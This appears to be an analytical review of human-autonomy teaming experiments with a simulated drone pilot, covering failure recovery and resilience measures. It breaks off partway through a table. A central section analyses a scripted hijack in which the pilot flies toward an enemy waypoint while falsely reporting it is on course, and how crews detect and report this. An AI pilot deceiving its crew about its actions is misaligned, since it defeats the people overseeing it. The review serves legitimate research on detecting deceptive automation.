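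Lematta argues that crews dealing with pilot failures benefited from an accurate understanding of what the pilot could normally do. The simulated pilot never confirmed messages, so the crew could learn nothing from its silence after an instruction. A single question about an altitude limit was also normal, and became suspicious only when the pilot repeated it.

### Persisting with the pilot

Crews had to correct the mistake as well as notice it, and the pilot might not respond to the first correction. In another invented example, the navigator has sent the full details of H-area, but the pilot writes, "What is the altitude restriction for H-area?" The navigator types "I already told you", which is true but doesn't answer the question. The pilot asks again, and the navigator repeats the whole message, including that there is no altitude restriction.

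The pilot asks for the details a third time. The navigator sends them again, though many people would by now have decided that the pilot was broken and turned to something else. The pilot stops asking, and the photographer then asks it to climb above 3,000 feet and gets the picture, four minutes after the first question and three minutes before time runs out.

Before the training study, Johnson and colleagues compared six teams and concluded that the two kinds of failure required different methods of recovery. Crews needed to share information promptly between workstations to recover from automation failures, whereas autonomy failures required them to recognize the pilot's mistake but persist with the pilot. Six teams is a small sample, but the contrast fits how the failures were designed.

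Persistence was a fitting response partly because the experimenters wrote the script so that it would work if a crew kept it up for long enough. A real program that can't parse a sentence may fail in the same way every time, and a navigator would then do better to reword the sentence. The ten-mission study can show whether people persist when persistence works, but not how often it would work with a real agent.

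A photographer who noticed the aircraft leaving early could respond without any insight into the pilot's language, by sending the same request to go back that the cheat sheet suggested after a bad photograph.

### The broken message link and the power failure

In the training study, crews met each failure only once. Mission 2 included a complete misunderstanding by the pilot and a failure of the photographer's display, which lasted 420 seconds instead of 300. Mission 3 included the pilot's full display failure and a partial misunderstanding. The last two missions included the new failures and the hijack.

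In Mission 4, the message link from the photographer to the pilot broke for 420 seconds. The pilot could still write to the photographer but had no information about the fault, so it could keep asking for altitude requirements and receive no answer. To recover, the photographer had to send messages through the navigator, whose link to the pilot still worked, and the crew then had to get a good photograph.

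As in the display failures, the crew sent information through another channel, but here the navigator had to relay it. A request that normally took one message now took two, and the navigator had to pass it on accurately while continuing to plan the route. A photographer who responded to the error message by trying again did not succeed, although persistence had helped with a confused pilot.

The power failure in Mission 5 lasted 330 seconds, and the screens went dark one at a time. The pilot lost the flight information display first, then the navigator lost theirs, then the photographer. The screens for their individual jobs failed next, in the same order, and the screens later came back in reverse order. Johnson and colleagues count six affected screens, two for each member, which would mean the separate chat screens kept working throughout.

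The photographer could still take the picture until the last screen lost power, but crews had to recognize early that the fault would affect everyone and send each other the necessary settings before the next screen went dark. They couldn't wait until somebody asked for a number, as they could in an ordinary display failure, because the person who had it might have lost it by then.

### How many failures the crews overcame

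In the ten-mission study, McNeese and colleagues report success rates of 65% for automation failures and 64% for autonomy failures. They describe these as proportions of the 22 teams, but no whole number of teams out of 22 gives 65%, so the figures are presumably averages over the nine missions with failures. If so, with each of the 22 teams facing nine failures of each kind, crews overcame about 129 of 198 automation failures and 127 of 198 autonomy failures.

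The average rates are almost identical, which is surprising if pilot failures were harder to notice. But *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that crews overcame more automation failures and fewer autonomy failures as the missions went on, though it doesn't give the size of either trend. Each mission's success rate depends on only 22 yes-or-no results for each kind of failure, so chance alone could easily move it by 10 percentage points from one mission to the next.

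### Whether the failures got harder

In the schedule that Grimm and colleagues give, crews did not face the same types of failure in every mission, so the trends could come from the schedule rather than any change in the crews.

| Mission | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Photographer's display | Complete misunderstanding |
| 3 | Pilot's display, partial | Early departure |
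| 4 | Pilot's display, full | Partial misunderstanding |
| 5 | Pilot's display, full | Early departure |
| 6 | Photographer's display | Complete misunderstanding |
| 7 | Pilot's display, partial | Early departure |
| 8 | Pilot's display, full | Partial misunderstanding |
| 9 | Pilot's display, partial | Partial misunderstanding |
| 10 | Pilot's display, full | Partial misunderstanding |

Lematta's schedule differs in two ways. Mission 9 has the photographer's display failure and an early departure, and the pilot's partial and full display failures are swapped throughout.

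Practice is a likely reason that crews got better at automation failures. The remedy for a blank display is the same every time, and a crew that has worked out who has which numbers can use that knowledge again. The schedule does not explain the improvement. In Lematta's version of the schedule, Missions 2 to 5 and 7 to 10 contain exactly the same mixture of display failures. In the version from Grimm and colleagues, the later missions are if anything slightly harder, because a partial failure of the pilot's display replaces a milder failure of the photographer's display.

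For autonomy failures, the schedule could be at least part of the explanation. Grimm and colleagues' version has one partial misunderstanding in Missions 2 to 5 and three in Missions 7 to 10. The researchers numbered the failure types by increasing complexity, with partial misunderstanding last. Suppose, for illustration, that crews always overcame 80% of complete misunderstandings, 70% of early departures and 50% of partial misunderstandings. Their average would then fall from 67.5% in the earlier four missions to 55% in the later four, even though they had become no worse at handling any type of failure. With Lematta's schedule, it would fall to 60%.

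Comparing Missions 3, 5 and 7 would be a better test, because both schedules have early departures in all three. If crews called the pilot back less often in Mission 7 than in Mission 3, a change in the type of failure could not be the reason. McNeese and colleagues give only one success rate for each type of failure, so their figures don't allow this comparison.

The training study suggests that difficulty matters. Its crews became less likely to overcome automation failures between Mission 2 and Mission 4 (p = 0.002), as the failures grew more complex. Their success with autonomy failures did not change significantly (p = 0.300). The trend for automation failures was the opposite of the one in the ten-mission study, probably because the training study's crews met a new equipment fault each time, while those in the ten-mission study met the same three repeatedly. However, the training study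 can't separate the effect of a failure's difficulty from that of its place in the sequence, because every crew met each failure in the same mission.

Loss of patience with the pilot is a more plausible explanation than tiredness for the decline in the ten-mission study. Crews trusted the pilot less by the end of the second session, and it never learned from their corrections. They kept communicating, though, and pushed more information as the missions went on. The sessions were long, but tiredness should have made crews worse at handling both kinds of failure. The harder schedule and the loss of patience could both have contributed, and the published averages don't separate their effects.

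### What the successful crews did

The researchers also coded messages from the ten-mission study as pushing or pulling information and divided each team's counts by the time it spent in each situation. Pushing included status updates, suggestions and plans, while pulling included questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests. The table shows the number of pushing messages per minute for all teams and for three groups based partly on how many failures they overcame.

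| Teams | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| High-performing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium-performing | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low-performing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

All three groups pushed more information when something went wrong. The high-performing teams also pushed clearly more during pilot failures than during equipment failures, while the low-performing teams showed no significant difference (1.42 versus 1.50). The groups did not differ significantly in the total number of messages they sent (p = 0.80), so a larger share of the high-performing teams' messages contained useful information.

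For most pilot failures, a crew had to send information again to recover, so recovering would almost automatically raise its rate of pushing. Pushing more would therefore not necessarily have rescued the weaker teams. The counts also included the simulated pilot's own messages, which matters most for pulling. Pulling rose from 0.78 messages a minute without a failure to 1.21 in automation failures and 1.43 in autonomy failures. The researchers had expected the better teams to pull less as failures grew more complex. But during a complete misunderstanding, the scripted pilot repeated its question, and each repetition counted as pulling.

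*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* compares two crews in Mission 10. In the successful crew, all three members sent messages more often during each failure, and the crew overcame every problem it faced. The other crew also sent more messages during a display failure, and recovered from it. But when the pilot itself failed, the navigator took no part in the conversation.

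## The simulated hijack

In the hijack, the pilot flew toward an enemy waypoint and told its teammates that it was going somewhere else. During the ordinary pilot failures, the pilot still worked with its crew to take photographs, and the crew could correct the failures by sending it better information.

The crew's usual remedies no longer worked. If they asked the pilot where it was going, it gave a false answer. Sending it the correct waypoint again made no difference because the pilot was not lost. Continuing to try them, which had worked with a confused pilot, gave the aircraft more time to reach enemy territory. To stop the hijack, a crew had to notice that the pilot's messages no longer matched the aircraft's movements, trust the movements over the messages, and report the problem to someone outside the crew.

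A crew could not identify a hijack from a false statement by the pilot alone. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues describe the hijacked pilot as giving false information about its destination, but they say the pilot could also misinform its teammates during an ordinary failure. A pilot that has mixed up two targets, for example, may name the wrong one by mistake. A teammate could distinguish the two cases by correcting the pilot, since only a confused pilot would eventually change course. But in the ordinary failures, the script had the pilot persist in a misunderstanding through several corrections, so a crew that relied on this test could lose minutes.

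### The last ten minutes of Mission 10

McNeese and colleagues place the hijack in the last ten minutes of Mission 10, as does Cooke, but Lematta places it in the last 20. Ten minutes is more likely, since the same attack lasted ten minutes in the training study. Before the hijack, the crew had already faced the mission's two ordinary failures, at the second and fourth targets.

Training had partly prepared the crew for the hijack. The experimenters had pointed out the enemy waypoint to the navigator and said the crew should avoid it and alert Intel, the simulated intelligence staff, if the aircraft moved toward it. But the training took place on the first day, and the hijack came at the end of the second, one or two weeks later. In between, the crew flew nine full missions in which no scheduled event called for this alert.

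The photographer could also make the report, but McNeese and colleagues mention the experimenters pointing out the waypoint only to the navigator. So a photographer might have seen that the aircraft was off course without knowing it was heading for the enemy.

As the aircraft flew toward the waypoint, the pilot denied that this was its destination. According to Cooke's slides, the pilot gave "appropriate feedback" while entering the wrong area, which presumably means it wrote what a crew would expect from a pilot on the right course. None of these accounts mentions tampering with the displays, so the crew could probably still read the distance and bearing to the target and the deviation from the planned course. They could not take over because only the pilot could steer the aircraft.

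When a participant reported the wrong course to Intel, an experimenter aborted the mission, and the researchers counted the failure as overcome. They did not count it as overcome if the crew only discussed the problem or only ordered the pilot to turn around.

A correct report therefore ended the mission, and the crew could take no more photographs. No other failure in the ten-mission study required the crew to give up the rest of a mission. Participants who cared about their score may have hesitated to report a hijack they weren't sure of.

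### What a crew could notice

In this invented example, the crew's next target is H-area, 6 miles away. A minute later, the photographer's screen shows a distance of 8 miles. The photographer writes to the pilot, "Are we headed to the next target? We appear to be off course." The pilot replies that it is on its way to H-area. The photographer's message is an example from the researchers' guide to coding messages, which Lematta reproduces.

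If the photographer accepts this answer and goes back to the camera settings, the crew loses its best chance of stopping the hijack. If the photographer watches the distance for another minute, it will grow to 10 miles, which contradicts the pilot. The photographer can then tell the navigator, who checks the map, sees the enemy waypoint ahead and writes to Intel. The crew can do all this without knowing why the pilot's answer was false.

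Crews already knew a harmless explanation for a growing distance. Every crew had seen it in at least three early departures, when telling the pilot to go back was enough. The most recent pilot failure, the partial misunderstanding earlier in Mission 10, also required the crew to send the pilot correct information until it changed its settings. A crew that responded to the hijack by repeating the details of H-area was doing what had worked before.

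Lematta argues that it helped to know how the pilot normally behaved, and this also applies to the hijack. An observant crew might have found it odd if a pilot that never even confirmed a message suddenly began reassuring them about its destination. McNeese and colleagues do not quote the false messages, so it is hard to tell how strong this clue was.

### Nine crews out of 22

McNeese and colleagues report that 41% of the 22 teams overcame the hijack, which works out to nine teams. The other 13 failed.

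With so few teams, the success rate among a much larger number of similar crews could be quite different. One way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that covers the true rate in about 95% of samples. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of teams and z is 1.96 (the value for 95%), the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

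With p = 9/22 and n = 22, this gives 0.42 ± 0.19, or about 23% to 61%. The result is therefore compatible with anything from about a quarter to about three fifths of such crews stopping the hijack. The interval accounts only for chance in which student crews took part, not for differences between students and military crews or between this attack and others.

The hijack seems to have been harder than the average failure. Crews overcame about 65% of the ordinary failures but stopped the hijack in nine of 22 attempts. At a 65% success rate, nine or fewer successes would occur only about 2% of the time, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

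However, 65% is an average over nine missions, and crews overcame fewer pilot failures as the missions went on. If their success rate for ordinary pilot failures had fallen to 55% by Mission 10, and the hijack was no harder than those failures, there would be about a 13% chance of nine or fewer successes, which is not very surprising. The best comparison would be with the partial misunderstanding that the same crews faced earlier in that mission, but McNeese and colleagues give only the overall average for pilot failures.

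The 41% figure also does not explain why the other crews failed. Some may never have noticed the change of course. Others may have noticed but believed the pilot's denial, kept ordering it to turn around, or forgotten to contact Intel. A clearer map might help crews that did not notice, but it would do little to help a navigator who saw the danger and forgot the procedure. The researchers logged every message, so they could at least separate the crews that discussed the wrong course from those that never mentioned it.

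The score also doesn't account for false alarms. A crew that reported an attack every time the pilot behaved strangely would have succeeded in the hijack scenario, but it would also have tried to abort missions over early departures and misunderstood altitudes, and so would have brought back few photographs. To judge how well people detect a hijacked pilot, researchers also need to know how often they report an attack when there isn't one.

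### Deception and the other difficulties

The researchers simulated one hijack per crew, always at the end of Mission 10, so they can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the pilot's lies rather than the circumstances.

Workload is an obvious alternative explanation. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* describes Mission 10 as the most challenging of the ten, and it may also have had the most targets. A photographer hurrying between targets has less time to wonder about a growing distance. The crew may also have been tired, because this was their sixth 40-minute mission of the day.

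The hijack was also new to the crews. Lematta counted messages that were unrelated to routine work on the targets and new for the crew in content, sender or recipient. The average fell from 42.8 in Mission 1 to 26.1 in Mission 8, then rose to 32.2 in Mission 9 and 44.7 in Mission 10, the highest of any mission. Lematta takes the Mission 10 figure as a sign that crews try new ways of communicating when they face a new problem. This is plausible, but the count covers all of Mission 10, not just the hijack, and it had already begun to rise in Mission 9, which had no new type of failure. Even if the hijack prompted new kinds of messages, most crews did not stop it.

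Comparing the hijack to crews' first attempts at each ordinary failure could show how much novelty matters. If crews overcame only about 40% of failures at the first attempt, the hijack would look no harder than other unfamiliar problems. But McNeese and colleagues report averages that combine first attempts with later ones.

I find habituation the most interesting alternative.

 

Before the hijack, each crew had dealt with nine pilot failures, all innocent mistakes, so they had good reason to expect the tenth to be innocent too. Demir and colleagues suggest that people may have let ordinary pilot failures continue because they trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little. They could be even more likely to do so when the pilot answers their doubts with a confident denial. Distrust might not have protected a crew either, because people who have come to see the pilot as incompetent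 may explain a wrong turn as more incompetence.

Demir and colleagues left the hijack out of their analysis because it happened only once. A better test of deception would have the pilot fly to the same enemy waypoint in every crew. When asked, the pilot would deny this to half of the crews, chosen at random, and name its real destination to the rest. If the crews with the honest pilot stopped the flight more often, the lie would be the likely reason, because workload, tiredness and experience would be about the same in both groups.

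Such an experiment would need roughly 65 crews in each group, or 130 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 65% and 41%. If each crew flew one mission after training, this would take 130 missions, compared with 220 in the ten-mission study, but the researchers would have to recruit and train almost six times as many people. They would need another experiment to study habituation, since crews on their first mission would not yet be used to the pilot's mistakes.

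### One crew that stopped the hijack and one that did not

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* also describes how its two example crews from Mission 10, one with high target processing efficiency and one with low, responded to the hijack. The high-efficiency crew, which had overcome the mission's other failures, again wrote more often than the other crew and stopped the hijack. The low-efficiency crew, whose navigator had been silent during the pilot's misunderstanding, did not stop it.

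The paper explains the second crew's performance by saying that the photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or was unaware of the attack. Singling out the photographer is odd, because the experimenters had pointed out the enemy waypoint to the navigator. The navigator, who had already dropped out of the conversation during one pilot failure, may have been the bigger problem.

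The paper also compares how predictable the two crews' communication was, using the same measure as the belief study. The successful crew scored 48% and the other 54%, which means the successful crew was less predictable. The paper nevertheless describes it as the more rigid of the two. This is probably a slip, since the paper concludes that more flexible teams overcame more failures. A difference of six percentage points between two crews is very weak evidence for either view.

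*The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) makes a similar comparison, possibly of the same two crews. The researchers chose one crew that had done well at overcoming the failures and the hijack and one that had done badly. They found that the better crew communicated more effectively during all three kinds of failure. Their entropy analysis suggested that it was also more flexible, both in its communication and in the system as a whole.

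These comparisons show what a good response can look like, but not what causes one. Any two crews differ in many ways, such as typing speed or how well the members get along. People also tend to write more once they have noticed a problem, and the report to Intel was itself a message. The extra communication may have been as much a result of detecting the hijack as a reason for it. Comparing messages from just before the first sign of suspicion, across all 22 crews, would help separate these explanations.

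### The hijack in the training study

Johnson and colleagues used the hijack again in Mission 5, the last mission of the training study. It lasted 600 seconds and followed the power failure. The pilot flew to an enemy waypoint while sending messages as if it were going to the correct one.

This time, to succeed, the crew had to report the attack to Intel, get back on course and take a good photograph. Since only the pilot could steer, the report presumably ended the attack and made the pilot cooperative again. The new rule removed one reason to hesitate, because the crew could continue its mission after making the report. It also made success harder, since a crew that detected the attack late might not have had time to return for the photograph.

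Johnson and colleagues classify the hijack as an autonomy failure and give no separate success rate for it. They appear to have included it when they tested whether success with autonomy failures differed between missions. The test has two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of missions compared, so it covered three missions. Only Missions 2, 3 and 5 had autonomy failures, and the one in Mission 5 was the hijack.

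The test found no significant difference, so the training study gives no clear sign that the hijack was harder than the two ordinary misunderstandings in Missions 2 and 3. The hijack may still have been harder, because with 30 crews, even a gap of 23 percentage points, like the one between ordinary pilot failures and the hijack in the ten-mission study, could well fail to reach significance.

If the hijack really was less of a special problem in the training study, there are several possible reasons. Mission 5 had 11 possible targets, the same number as Mission 1, so the crews were not unusually busy. They had already faced two misunderstandings and one hybrid failure, instead of nine pilot failures. They had also trained the same day, so any warning about the enemy waypoint would have been fresh. Two thirds of the crews had received special training, which might have affected the result.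 Publishing the success rate for the hijack alone, especially among the ten crews with the standard training, would be an easy way to learn more.

Counting the hijack as an autonomy failure makes sense in that the trouble lay with the pilot and not the equipment, but it groups together problems that need nearly opposite responses. Johnson and colleagues write that in autonomy failures, participants could only rely on the pilot or give up, because nobody else could steer. That is true of a misunderstanding, but in the hijack, relying on the pilot was the mistake, and the crew could also contact Intel.

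Combining the hijack with ordinary failures in one success rate could also hide the effects of one kind of training. The experimenters told ten of the crews that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. This is good advice for a misunderstanding, but in a hijack it gives crews an innocent explanation for the wrong course and a reason to keep writing to the pilot. The advice could therefore have helped with ordinary failures and done harm in the hijack.

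### Other experiments on hacked drones

Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied attacks on drones without having a teammate lie to participants, who each controlled several unmanned aircraft through one interface. Participants needed significantly more time to respond to cyber events, whatever their background, and workload affected how accurately they responded to them. Aviators and video gamers performed about equally well overall, and both did better than people with neither background.

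Stutts's results make it more plausible that an attack is hard to handle in its own right, and that a busy Mission 10 would have made things worse. Given the difference between gamers and others, the researchers could check whether Arizona crews with gamers stopped the hijack more often, since Lematta lists experience with multiplayer video games among the topics of the final questionnaire. With only nine successes, though, they could detect only a very large difference.

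Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, planned an experiment in which the display could be false. A single pilot uses one or two drones to search enemy land for casualties. Malicious software secretly changes the drone's waypoints, and a second attack on the control station's display can hide that the drone is off course. In Arizona, a suspicious crew could apparently check the pilot's story against the screens, but here the same check could reassure the operator when something was wrong.

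The operator instead has help from Sentinel, a monitoring program on a separate computer that looks for inconsistencies in the control data, warns of an attack and suggests ways to recover. The 12 planned scenarios include three of each type: an attack with an alert, an attack without an alert, a false alert, and neither an attack nor an alert. The researchers can therefore measure both how often people act on false alarms and how often they miss attacks, which was not possible with the Arizona score.

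The plan also varies attacks independently of workload. Half of the scenarios with an attack have many targets and half have few, and the same is true of the scenarios without one. The researchers vary ten such factors at once, including battery power and the number of drones, using a balanced arrangement called a Plackett–Burman design. With only 12 scenarios, this design is good for finding which factors matter most, but it could not cleanly show how they combine, such as whether a heavy workload does more harm during an attack than at other times.

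Operators in this experiment have more choices than the Arizona crews. They can restore the original waypoints, switch to manual guidance, land the drone, call in another one, ignore the alert or abandon the mission. They can also test a solution before relying on it, though this takes time. The experiment is therefore better suited to studying what people do once they suspect an attack, while the Arizona hijack mainly tested whether crews would become suspicious and report it.

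*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a later report on the project from the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US research network, describes how researchers recruited pilots at the Air Force Institute of Technology and taught them about cyberattacks and Sentinel before the first mission. Kim and colleagues wanted this preparation because their group had earlier found that operators without it did not respond to a detected attack in time or choose dependable solutions. But people who have just been taught about cyberattacks will be looking for one. The Arizona navigators, by contrast, had heard about a single dangerous waypoint at least a week earlier, and had since spent most of their time helping a pilot that made mistakes unrelated to any attack.

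## How recovery and resilience were measured

Team resilience is a team's capacity to notice a disruption, find a new way of working and restore its performance. A crew can be very good at routine photography without being very resilient. In the ten-mission study, the ordinary failures affected only two of the 11 or more targets in a mission, so a fast, well-practiced crew could fail at both and still finish with a high mission score.

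Resilience also differs from robustness, which means that a disruption never lowers performance. If the photographer's display goes blank on the way to H-area and the crew still gets its picture as quickly as usual, the crew is robust. If the crew takes three minutes longer but is back to its normal speed at the next target, it has recovered. Grimm and colleagues, however, count both robustness and recovery as forms of resilience. This makes measurement awkward because a crew that never slowed down has no recovery to measure.

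### What the yes-or-no score misses

The score for overcoming a failure does not account for recovery time or partial recovery. For example, when the pilot's display fails, a crew might immediately work out who has the missing readings and send them to the pilot every 30 seconds. But if the photographer chooses the wrong camera setting and the picture is bad, the crew scores 0, the same as a crew that ignored the pilot altogether.

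Grimm and colleagues count a failure as overcome if the crew photographs the affected target, so a crew can also score 1 by luck. For example, if the aircraft is still at a suitable altitude from the previous target, the photographer may get a good picture even though nobody answers the pilot's questions.

Luck also affects the totals. If a crew has a 65% chance of overcoming each of its 18 ordinary failures, it will overcome 11.7 on average, but anything from 8 to 15 would be unsurprising. Two equally capable crews would have totals at least three apart in more than a third of comparisons.

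### Timing the new plan

In *Measuring Resilience*, Hoffman and Hancock (2017) proposed measuring resilience by dividing the response to a disruption into stages and timing each one. Researchers could use this method to compare very different systems. The proposal was conceptual, and they said it still needed development and validation.

For the ten-mission study, Demir and colleagues adapted two of these times, how long a crew took to design a new process and how long the crew took to carry it out. They calculated both from when each crew member sent messages, and expressed each as a share of the mission's 2,400 seconds.

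In this invented example, the pilot keeps asking two crews for the altitude limit at H-area. The designing stage ends when the navigator resends the details to correct the pilot, and the carrying-out stage ends with a good photograph.

| | Designing | Carrying out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 40 s (1.7%) | 200 s (8.3%) | 240 s (10%) |
| Crew B | 180 s (7.5%) | 60 s (2.5%) | 240 s (10%) |

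Both crews overcame the failure in four minutes. Crew A spotted the problem early but struggled to communicate it to the pilot, while Crew B took three minutes to notice it. Neither the yes-or-no score nor the total time would show this difference. Crew A might benefit most from practice in wording its messages, and Crew B from watching the chat more closely.

Every mission had the same length, so dividing by 2,400 changes only the units. The division would be useful for comparing this experiment with one that had longer or shorter missions.

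Message times can mislead because a navigator may understand a problem for a minute before typing anything, and that minute would count as slow design. Crews that never recover are a bigger difficulty because they have no finishing time. If researchers leave them out, the average looks too fast. If researchers assign them the full length of the failure, usually 420 seconds or 17.5% of the mission, a crew that was about to succeed gets the same time as one that had no idea what was happening.

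### Slower recovery at the same success rate

Demir and colleagues found that crews were more resilient and progressed toward their targets more successfully during automation failures than during autonomy failures. Their two-page paper gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

They suggest three explanations. Equipment failures were more explicit because at least one crew member interacted with the others about them. The pilot's abnormal behavior was less straightforward, so people took longer to identify it. People may also have trusted the pilot too much to intervene.

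The explanations based on how easily crews noticed a failure fit the experiment's design well. Overtrust fits the message counts less well, because crews pushed more information per minute during pilot failures than during equipment failures. However, a crew could still have waited two minutes out of trust and then typed a lot.

The script is another likely cause of the extra time, because even a crew that identified a misunderstanding immediately might have to correct the pilot several times. Separate averages for the time spent designing the new process and the time spent carrying it out would help tell these causes apart. Slowness to notice pilot failures should mainly lengthen the design time, while delays from the script should mainly lengthen the time spent carrying out the process.

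The result is consistent with the nearly equal success rates for the two kinds of failure. If the limit is 400 seconds, a crew that typically needs 120 seconds to deal with a blank display and 300 seconds to deal with a confused pilot will succeed at both. The extra three minutes still matter, because over nine pilot failures they would add up to 27 minutes, or about two thirds of a mission.

The way the researchers set the time limits may also have evened out the success rates. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) reports that the limit depended on the difficulty of the failure, and that the researchers set it at around 400 seconds based on trial runs. Giving crews more time for harder failures would tend to make success rates similar across failures.

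### Performance at the next target

Grimm and colleagues also measured recovery by comparing two targets. They took target processing efficiency at the target after a failure and subtracted the efficiency at the target where the failure happened:

recovery score = efficiency at the next target − efficiency at the affected target

They call this the "ground truth resilience score". Their examples include two pilot failures from the ten-mission study and two hijacks from the training study.

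| Example | Affected target | Next target | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot failure, efficient crew | 938 | 974 | 36 |
| Pilot failure, inefficient crew | 622 | 935 | 313 |
| Hijack, efficient crew | 974 | 980 | 6 |
| Hijack, inefficient crew | 458 | 853 | 395 |

A crew can therefore get a high recovery score only if its first score is low. The crew that scored 938 during the pilot failure handled it better than the crew that scored 622, but got a much lower recovery score. A crew that does badly at both targets, scoring say 600 and then 610, also gets a low recovery score, so the difference is hard to interpret without both target scores.

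Target processing efficiency counts only the seconds spent inside a target's radius, which is a further problem for the hijack figures. A crew could fly toward the enemy for several minutes, return, photograph the target in 26 seconds and still score 974.

Because low scores were ambiguous, Grimm and colleagues sorted crews from both experiments by their most frequent pattern. In 29 cases, the crew did well at both the affected target and the next one. In nine, it did badly and then recovered, and in 19 it did badly at both. No crew typically did well during the failure and badly afterward. These cases total 57, but the two experiments had only 52 crews, perhaps because some crews had two equally common patterns and were counted twice. Either way, most crews that did well at the next target had also done well during the failure, so robustness was more common than recovery.

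The researchers also argue from correlations that low recovery scores came mainly from robust crews. Efficiency at the affected target had a correlation of −0.63 with the recovery score for pilot failures in the ten-mission study, and −0.76 for the hijack in the training study. A correlation of −1 would mean that one number falls by a fixed amount for each unit the other rises. But the recovery score is calculated by subtracting efficiency at the affected target, which tends to make the correlation negative. If scores at the two targets had the same spread and were unrelated, the correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The observed values are close to this, so they are weak evidence about resilience, and the count of patterns is better evidence.

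### Reorganization in messages, controls and aircraft

A crew that meets a failure has to depart from its routine, and Grimm and colleagues tried to detect that departure directly. In *Modeling Human-Autonomy Team Coordination using Layered Dynamics*, Gorman (2021) explains the underlying idea, paraphrasing the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, that a team must be able to vary its coordination at least as much as its environment demands to remain effective. For example, a crew that sends only its routine messages cannot give the current altitude to a pilot whose display is blank.

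Once a second, the researchers recorded 39 signals from the simulator. Nine covered messages between crew members, nine covered the aircraft, such as changes in its speed and altitude, and 21 covered the controls, such as the camera settings and route planning. The combination of signals at any moment is the system's state. The researchers then moved a two-minute window along the mission, second by second, and calculated the entropy within it:

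entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the window that the system spends in a particular state, and the sum covers all the states in the window. In a two-minute window, the entropy is 0 if the system stays in one state, 2 if it spends 30 seconds in each of four states (so every p is 1/4), and 3 if it spends 15 seconds in each of eight. Grimm and colleagues call this variety "reorganization".

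In the ten-mission study, reorganization was greatest during pilot failures, lower during equipment failures and lowest during routine flight. This fits the finding that pilot failures took longer to handle. But a confused pilot that keeps changing altitude and repeating questions adds variety, so some of the measured reorganization came from the failure itself rather than the crew's response. The statistical test also treats up to 36 averages from each crew as separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than 22 crews can provide.

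High-, medium- and low-performing crews showed similar increases in reorganization during failures (p = 0.92). The researchers had expected a larger increase in the better crews. They suggest that responding in time mattered more than how much a crew varied its behavior.

In a shorter analysis of the same experiment, *Layered Dynamics and System Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams Under Degraded Conditions*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2019) conclude that low-performing teams anticipated targets poorly because they took too long to interact with the technology. The researchers also link variety in the messages and the aircraft's behavior to better adaptation to both kinds of failure.

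### How quickly crews reorganized

Grimm and colleagues recorded three times after a failure began: when reorganization first rose or fell to an unusual level, when it was most extreme and when it was last at an unusual level. For example, if the entropy first becomes unusually high 45 seconds after a display fails, peaks at 110 seconds and is last unusually high at 190 seconds, the researchers would associate those times with starting a response, adapting and recovering, respectively.

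The researchers set the threshold for "unusual" separately for each failure, using only the values recorded during it. This guaranteed a starting time, a peak time and an end time for every failure, even when the crew barely responded, because some moments will always be more varied than others.

For pilot failures in the ten-mission study, crews had higher target processing efficiency when the aircraft's behavior reorganized sooner. The correlations were between −0.32 and −0.33, so reorganization times account for about 11% of the variation in efficiency. For equipment failures, the correlations were weaker, and some had the opposite sign. Crews whose controls reorganized later were slightly more likely to overcome the failure (correlations of about 0.17).

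Only an experimenter could fly the aircraft, which makes the result for pilot failures harder to interpret. An early burst of altitude changes may mean that the crew quickly got through to the pilot, or that the script called for erratic flying at that point. The researchers also used only the times when people sent and read messages, not the content, so a message saying "I already told you" affects the message signals in the same way as one giving the altitude the pilot needs.

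Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 correlations for this experiment. If none of the relationships were real, about ten would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Thirty-two did, but many of these overlap because the starting, peak and ending times usually gave nearly identical results. To guard against chance findings, the researchers focused on correlations stronger than 0.3. There were only three, all between the aircraft's behavior and efficiency during pilot failures.

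These three results did not reappear in the training study. The closest match was for equipment failures, where faster reorganization of the aircraft went with higher efficiency (correlations of about −0.28). The relationship was strongest in the messages for the hybrid failure and appeared in the system as a whole for the power failure, but there was no relationship for the broken message link. Crews whose whole system reorganized sooner were more likely to stop the hijack, with correlations of about −0.4 across 30 crews.

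*Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Grimm, 2020), a master's thesis on the same two experiments, describes a common pattern in which faster reorganization went with higher target processing efficiency and slower reorganization went with higher recovery scores. Slow crews tended to do badly at the affected target, which left them more room to improve at the next one, so their higher recovery scores should not be read as an advantage of being slow.

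The general claim that quick adaptation helps is plausible, and both experiments give it some support. But the method is not ready for identifying resilient crews, because a trainer would need to know in advance whether to watch the messages, the controls or the aircraft, and which one to watch depended on the type of failure. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a simpler experiment with fewer signals and failures.

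### New kinds of message

Lematta measured resilience by the new kinds of message that crews sent outside their routine work on the targets. For example, a photographer's first report to the navigator about a blank display would count, but an identical report two missions later would not. Lematta expected the best crews to try more new kinds of message, because doing so might help them discover useful ways of working together.

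| Group | Teams | New messages per mission | Failures overcome per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 5 | 45.6 | 1.8 |
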